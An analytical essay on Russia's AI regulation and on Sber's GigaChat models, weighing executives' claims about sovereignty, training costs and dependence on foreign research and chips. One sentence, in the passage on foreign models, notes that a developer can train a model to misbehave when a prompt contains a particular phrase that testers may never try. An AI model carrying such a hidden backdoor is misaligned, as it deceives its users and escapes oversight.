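The interviewer suggested that a general law on AI was like a law on "matrix multiplication", the arithmetic that neural networks run on. Markov took up the comparison and said that AI has so many uses that rules should depend on the field in which people use it. He described the American approach as working this way, with standards for particular areas, some state laws and no single federal act.

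Markov said China has several narrower acts that mostly set out goals and priorities and contain almost no penalties, apart from blocking a service whose owner fails to fix a violation. This understates how strict the rules are. The 2023 measures he cited require a security assessment and registration for services that can influence public opinion, and they refer violations to other laws that carry fines and criminal penalties.

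He criticised the EU's AI Act most harshly. He said that if developers of large language models obeyed all its requirements, "such models would simply never appear", and that Europe therefore makes special exceptions for companies like the French developer Mistral. The text of the Act does not support this. Developers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of models that pose "systemic risk" have heavier duties, such as testing for serious risks and reducing them. The Act presumes such risk when training takes more than 10²⁵ operations. Training ruGPT-3 Large took at most 1.1 × 10²¹, about nine thousand times fewer.

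The Act relaxes the documentation duties for open-source models below the systemic-risk level, whether or not the developer is European. Mistral had lobbied for lighter rules, so Markov's suspicion has some basis. But the duties took effect in August 2025, and Mistral released Mistral Large 3 with open weights that December, the month of his interview. The prediction had already failed when it was published, although the European Commission could not fine model developers until August 2026.

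His complaint that the Act was half-baked has held up better. In 2026 the EU postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The postponed duties are the part of the Act that best addresses Markov's main worry. They cover systems used to assess whether a person should get credit, and the Act gives people a right to an explanation of decisions based on those systems, which is close to what Markov wanted for the refused borrower.

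### Russia's law of 2026

Markov described Russia's approach as similar to the American one, with a larger role for self-regulation. Members of the AI Alliance, a body founded by companies and academics, commit to common standards. He thought state-accredited organisations of this kind might eventually issue licences in fields that need stricter rules.

Within eight months Russia had a federal law, which President Putin signed in July 2026. Most of it took effect on 1 September. It covers large foundation models, which are general models that others can build on. According to the Moscow city news agency, the bill that the Duma, the lower house of parliament, approved at first reading set the threshold at one billion parameters. That threshold would cover the 1.3-billion-parameter ruGPT-3 XL but not ruGPT-3 Large, regardless of how either was used. This is regulation by technology, which Markov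 had found odd, although much of the law offers help rather than restrictions.

The law supports two classes of AI model. "Sovereign" models may contain only Russian components, while "national" ones may build on open foreign models. ПРАЙМ's *В России с 1 сентября вступили в силу положения о регулировании ИИ* (2026) explained that developers of both can receive state support, and the law also gives them access to government data for training. In June, the Russian security news site SecurityLab judged that Sber, Markov's employer, fitted the sovereign class and its competitor Yandex the national one, so Sber stands to gain.

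The government newspaper Российская газета reported that both classes must respect "traditional spiritual and moral values". This requirement applies to the tool rather than its user, so Markov's pencil argument would count against it as much as against any European rule.

In June CNews reported that the government had dropped the idea of banning foreign models and would not force businesses to switch to Russian ones. But by 26 November the digital ministry had named four fields where it wanted stricter rules, and SecurityLab said the aim was to make Russian AI compulsory there. A day later the ministry published draft rules for the two classes for public discussion, with the main provisions due to take effect on 1 March 2027, according to Life.ru. An expert told Business FM radio that the paperwork could slow the development of Russian models.

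## The case for training language models in Russia

The original reason for a Russian GPT-3 was that OpenAI's model had learned mostly from English. That reason had weakened by 2023, when fine-tuned LLaMA models did better than ruGPT-3.5 on Russian tests. Training models in Russia therefore needs another justification, and Markov gave one in a December 2025 interview with Наука и инновации.

### A production line for models

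Markov listed three Russian advantages: a strong mathematical tradition, experience with large engineering projects, and the use of advanced software in real businesses, above all at Sber. He also said developers compete less over the best architecture than over "production complexes", meaning organisations, together with their computers and research culture, that can keep turning out models. He wanted Sber to stop relying on gifted individuals and build a kind of scientific production line.

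Markov's best argument for training language models in Russia is that a model goes out of date within a year or two, but the people who made it can make the next one. Much the same team at Sber made ruGPT-3 and then ruDALL-E, reusing code from the first. The argument doesn't depend on any particular Russian model being the best in the world, but it does depend on Sber keeping its staff and finding enough chips.

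In *How Russia is losing the AI race*, Mironenko quoted a source who knew several people in important positions on Yandex's language-model team who had gone to work abroad, some of them at OpenAI. Another source said Russian employers could not match the money or professional satisfaction available abroad.

The economist Aleksei Kiselev (2026), in *Russia Is Not Even a Contender in the Global AI Race*, thinks Russia has the talent but lacks the institutions. He cites the MIT professor Loren Graham, who said in 2016 that Russia invents well but fails to commercialise its inventions because property rights are weak, the courts are not independent and there is no political competition. "You want the milk without the cow," Graham told the Russians. Kiselev calls GigaChat a niche product for the domestic market, particularly the state sector.

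His criticism counts against Markov's third advantage. Sber does use AI in a large working business, but a state-controlled bank can pay for a model and supply it with users whether or not anyone else would buy it. Sber's use of AI is therefore weak evidence about Russian business in general.

Markov acknowledged that scarce computing power, a high degree of monopoly in electronics and the West's tightening export controls were obstacles. He hoped that conventional electronics was near the end of its development and that quite different computing devices might replace it in 10 to 20 years, when Russia could take "a worthy place" in AI. In 2021 he had told Serokell that Sber wanted to compete as an equal with the leading Western laboratories, so his ambition seems to have become more modest.

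A new kind of device would make some of today's factories obsolete, but Russia would still have to make or buy the device. The countries that lead in chips are well placed to lead in whatever replaces them. Markov did not explain why Russia would get the new devices early, or how it should keep up until then.

### Influence, insurance and the "nuclear club"

Sber's executives have gone further. Anton Frolov, the senior vice-president in charge of generative AI, told the state broadcaster's news site Vesti (*В Сбербанке оценили влияние политики открытости при создании ИИ-моделей*, 2026) that open models were an important tool of influence over the foundations of AI worldwide. He also said that building a foundation model was as complex as creating a nuclear or space programme, and that very few countries could afford it. Alexander Vedyakhin, Sberbank's first deputy chief executive, had earlier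 told Fabrichnaya and Bryanski of Reuters that countries with their own language models were forming a new "nuclear club".

Markov made neither claim in his two interviews. He mentioned nuclear technology as an example of danger and defended open source because it helps science.

The nuclear comparison is exaggerated. Frolov himself told TNGlobal that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, had shown that a powerful model does not need a trillion-dollar budget or enormous computing resources. Individual companies train such models, and Sber is not the only one in Russia. In June 2022 Yandex published YaLM 100B, a model with 100 billion parameters, under the Apache 2.0 license. Yandex had trained it on Russian and English text for 65 days with 800 Nvidia A100 cards. In September 2026 Yandex released Alice AI Foundation LLM, another model trained from scratch (Открытые системы, 2026, *Яндекс разместил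 в открытом доступе свою новую ИИ-модель*).

There is little sign of influence abroad so far. Sber has offered its technology to countries in Asia, Africa and Latin America that worry about the security of their data in Western models, according to dev.ua's *The Russian Federation is trying to promote its own "sovereign AI"*. But Hugging Face counted only 1,308 downloads in a month for the main version of GigaChat 3.5 Ultra. The number is low partly because few organisations can run such a large model. US sanctions on Sber may also put some users off.

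Vedyakhin also presented domestic models as insurance against restrictions on foreign ones. In the AI Alliance's *Alexander Vedyakhin commented on the potential risks in the event of restrictions* (2026), he discussed what would happen if China limited access to its models. He said the Alliance's companies had built theirs "as a sovereign stack, independent of external suppliers". He expected access to become more regulated, but not to be cut off completely. Frolov was more alarmed and told TNGlobal that access to open models could end at any moment.

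That is true of future models but not of those people have already downloaded. The loss would still matter, because old models soon fall behind. If Chinese companies stopped publishing, a country with experienced teams could continue from the last open release, while a country that had only ever fine-tuned other people's models would have more to learn. This is a reason to keep a few experienced teams, which is close to Vedyakhin's request, reported by Reuters, for at least two or three original Russian models.

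He also told Reuters that confidential information must not go into a foreign model. He confused where a model was trained with where it runs. A ministry that runs a Chinese model on its own server in Moscow sends no data to China. A better reason for caution is that a developer can train a model to misbehave when a prompt contains a particular phrase, and testers may never try that phrase.

### From Ultra Preview to GigaChat 4

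In ruGPT-3, every token passes through all of the network's layers in full. The open GigaChat models use a mixture of experts instead. Most layers contain many small networks, called experts, and a router that scores them for each token and runs only the best few. In GigaChat 4 the router chooses eight of 256 experts, and one shared expert handles every token:

layer's output = shared expert + weighted sum of the eight chosen experts.

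The router's scores are the weights in the sum. About 41 billion of the model's 708 billion parameters are used for each token, so the model needs roughly a seventeenth of the computation of a dense model of the same size. It saves no memory, because any expert may be needed for the next token.

| Flagship | Weights opened | Total parameters | Active per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GigaChat 3 Ultra Preview | November 2025 | 702 billion | 36 billion |
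| GigaChat 3.5 Ultra | July 2026 | 432 billion | 28 billion |
| GigaChat 4 | November 2026 | 708 billion | 41 billion |

When Sber opened Ultra Preview, it said it wanted to become "an open foundation for the entire country", IT Brief New Zealand reported. Version 3.1 came next, then 3.5 Ultra, which was about 40% smaller but better at code and mathematics. In September 2026 Sber added a separate reasoning model, which works through intermediate steps before it answers. GigaChat 4 combines quick answers and reasoning in one set of weights. Antipov (2026) reports in *Сбер выпустил ИИ-монстра с 708 млрд параметров. Забрать его может любой* that the weights are open under the MIT licence and that Sber also published the base model and training checkpoints.

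Four flagship models in about a year is good evidence that Sber has something like Markov's production line, though the quality of its output is uneven. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software faults, GigaChat 4 scored 80.9%, up from 64.7% for its predecessor. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, it scored 71.3%, ahead of DeepSeek 4.1 (61.8%) but behind Mistral's latest large model (77.8%). On HLE, a set of hard academic questions, it scored only 23.9%, compared with 43.4% for DeepSeek.

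The gap was even wider on DeepSWE, a test of long software projects. Faisal (2026), in *Russia's Sber Releases GigaChat 4*, reports 35.4% for GigaChat 4 and 74.3% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. He also points out that Sber did not compare GigaChat 4 with the strongest open models, such as Kimi K3 and Qwen 3.8.

The rule of thumb used for ruGPT-3 also gives the size of this training run, if one counts only the active parameters. Sber aimed for about 20 trillion tokens, so

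6 × (4.1 × 10¹⁰) × (2 × 10¹³) ≈ 4.9 × 10²⁴ operations.

That is at least 4,000 times as much as ruGPT-3 Large needed. At 20 trillion operations per second per card, all of Christofari would have taken six and a half years. A newer Nvidia H100 might reach 400 trillion, so a thousand of them could finish in about 20 weeks. Mironenko priced such cards at $30,000 to $40,000 each before the extra cost of getting them into Russia, so a thousand would cost $30–40 million. Failed runs, experiments and salaries would add a lot, but the total is still closer to the budget of a large company project than to that of a space programme.

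It is unclear how much of this is Markov's work. Наука и инновации credits him with leading research on GigaChat, while TNGlobal credits Frolov with overseeing its research and development. *GigaChat Family*, the 2025 technical paper by Mamedov, Kosarev and colleagues, has 33 authors, and Markov is not one of them. A research director may well lead a project without being an author of its papers, but this paper gives no grounds for attributing the design to him.

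### Starting from a Chinese model

Novosibirsk State University took a cheaper course. In December 2024 it presented Menon, which it had adapted from Qwen, the open model family of the Chinese company Alibaba. www1.ru's *Replaces ChatGPT and "GigaChat"* (2024) reported that the university trained it on more than 700,000 Russian-language tasks. Menon is the Russian title of Plato's *Meno*, so it is probably the model that bond005 describes in *Meno-Tiny-0.1* as a version of Qwen with 1.5 billion parameters.

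If so, and if each task averaged a generous 1,000 tokens, one pass over the data would take

6 × (1.5 × 10⁹) × (7 × 10⁸) ≈ 6.3 × 10¹⁸ operations.

At 20 trillion operations per second, a single V100 could do that in under four days. Menon is far smaller than GigaChat 4 and cannot replace it. The saving comes from starting with Qwen, which Alibaba had already paid to train, and a company with more GPUs could adapt a much larger Qwen model in the same way.

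Sber's own comparison of GigaChat 3.5 Ultra with DeepSeek V3.2, on the GigaChat model's Hugging Face page, suggests that training from scratch improves a model's Russian in some ways. DeepSeek's model was larger and, by then, about seven months old.

| Russian-language test | GigaChat 3.5 Ultra | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|
| MERA, mixed tasks | 67.3 | 61.7 |
| RuBQ, factual questions | 81.0 | 78.3 |
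| Arena Hard Ru, open-ended requests | 69.5 | 69.3 |
| Ru LLM Arena, open-ended requests | 62.9 | 63.6 |
| POLLUX, writing and other tasks | 65.2 | 65.6 |

GigaChat was ahead on MERA and on facts, and about level on open-ended requests. In Russian dialogue, GigaChat 4 scored 86 points to Qwen 3.5's 82, according to Sber's figures in ITWeb's *GigaChat 4, Kandinsky 6.5 and other AI initiatives* (2026). As recently as January 2025, there was little sign that any models except American ones could deliver what Russia wanted from AI, even in Russian, according to an opinion piece in The Moscow Times (2025). Sber has since caught up with several open foreign models in Russian, but its lead over them is small.

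Adapting an existing model can also fix some of the language problems that once justified training one from scratch, such as a tokenizer that splits Russian words into too many pieces. The Ruadapt project changes an existing model's tokenizer and adapts the model to the new one.

Frolov's main objection to adapting foreign models is the lack of control. He compared a foreign model to a compiled program, which people can run but can't easily change, and said that adapting one breaks its core knowledge. Fine-tuning can make a model forget things, and only the original developer chooses what goes into the first stage of training. But a Russian company that builds on GigaChat doesn't control that stage either. It depends on Sber instead of Alibaba, which is safer if the company fears a foreign government but doesn't help it find out what was in the training data.

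GigaChat 4 is free for commercial use but needs 16 H100 cards. Its small version, with 37 billion parameters, runs on one card, but Faisal reports that its licence is non-commercial. The small companies that would gain most from a free Russian model therefore have a reason to stay with Qwen.

Many Russian developers already build on foreign open models. In July 2026 the AI Alliance (2026) quoted Vedyakhin praising T-Lite and T-Pro, open models from T-Bank, as Russian developments that spare people from relying on foreign alternatives. Yet according to bond005's *Meno-Lite-0.1*, Meno-Lite descends from Qwen2.5-7B through T-Lite 1.0 and then a Ruadapt model. So at least that version of T-Lite was an adapted Chinese model. The same chain is also a good example of the cooperation Markov praised in 2021, because three Russian groups each improved on the previous one's published work.

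It did not give them practice in the first stage of training. Teams that adapt models learn to prepare data, fine-tune and test, but not how to keep a run stable on thousands of GPUs or which mixture of text to start with. Learning those skills is the strongest reason for at least one Russian group to train from scratch, even when the resulting model is no better than an adapted one.

### Foreign research and foreign chips

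Markov told Наука и инновации that Sber trains GigaChat's language models from scratch on data it collected and prepared itself. He added that Sber doesn't invent its own programming languages or frameworks, though it rewrites a good deal of framework code. His account is more careful than Vedyakhin's claim of independence from external suppliers.

The models' design draws heavily on published foreign work. *GigaChat Family* discusses two earlier mixtures of experts, Mixtral from France and DeepSeek MoE from China, and the files of an early open model, ai-sage's *GigaChat-20B-A3B-instruct*, include one called "modelling_deepseek.py". GigaChat 4 has 16 layers of DeepSeek Sparse Attention, which picks out the most relevant parts of a long text. Its other 48 attention layers use Gated DeltaNet, a method from researchers at MIT and Nvidia that requires computation only in proportion to the length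 of the text.

Sber borrowed published ideas, but for version 3.5 it also designed its own combination of attention layers and added mechanisms to keep training stable. Markov's production line is supposed to develop this kind of skill. Borrowing is normal in this field, and Markov argues for open source on the assumption that everyone does it.

Frolov told Vesti that any engineer could inspect the open flagships and confirm that they were entirely Russian. An engineer could compare the weights with DeepSeek's for signs of copying, and the training checkpoints make this check more convincing. But the weights don't reveal all the text used in training, including any that foreign models generated.

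The chips are the weakest part of the claim to independence. Sber trained GigaChat 3.5 Ultra entirely in FP8, a format that stores each number in one byte. Neither the V100s in Christofari nor Nvidia's next generation, the A100, can calculate directly in FP8, so Sber presumably used H100s or comparable chips. The United States has required a licence to export H100s to Russia since 2022. Mironenko reported that Russian companies were getting graphics cards through parallel imports, which are goods brought in through other countries without the maker's consent.

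A domestic model does not protect Russia from losing its supply of graphics cards. Downloaded copies of Qwen would still work if Chinese companies stopped publishing weights, but Sber can get more cards only if someone supplies them. Vedyakhin acknowledged to Reuters that sanctions made it hard for Russia to match the leaders in computing power, and he expected the gap to grow.
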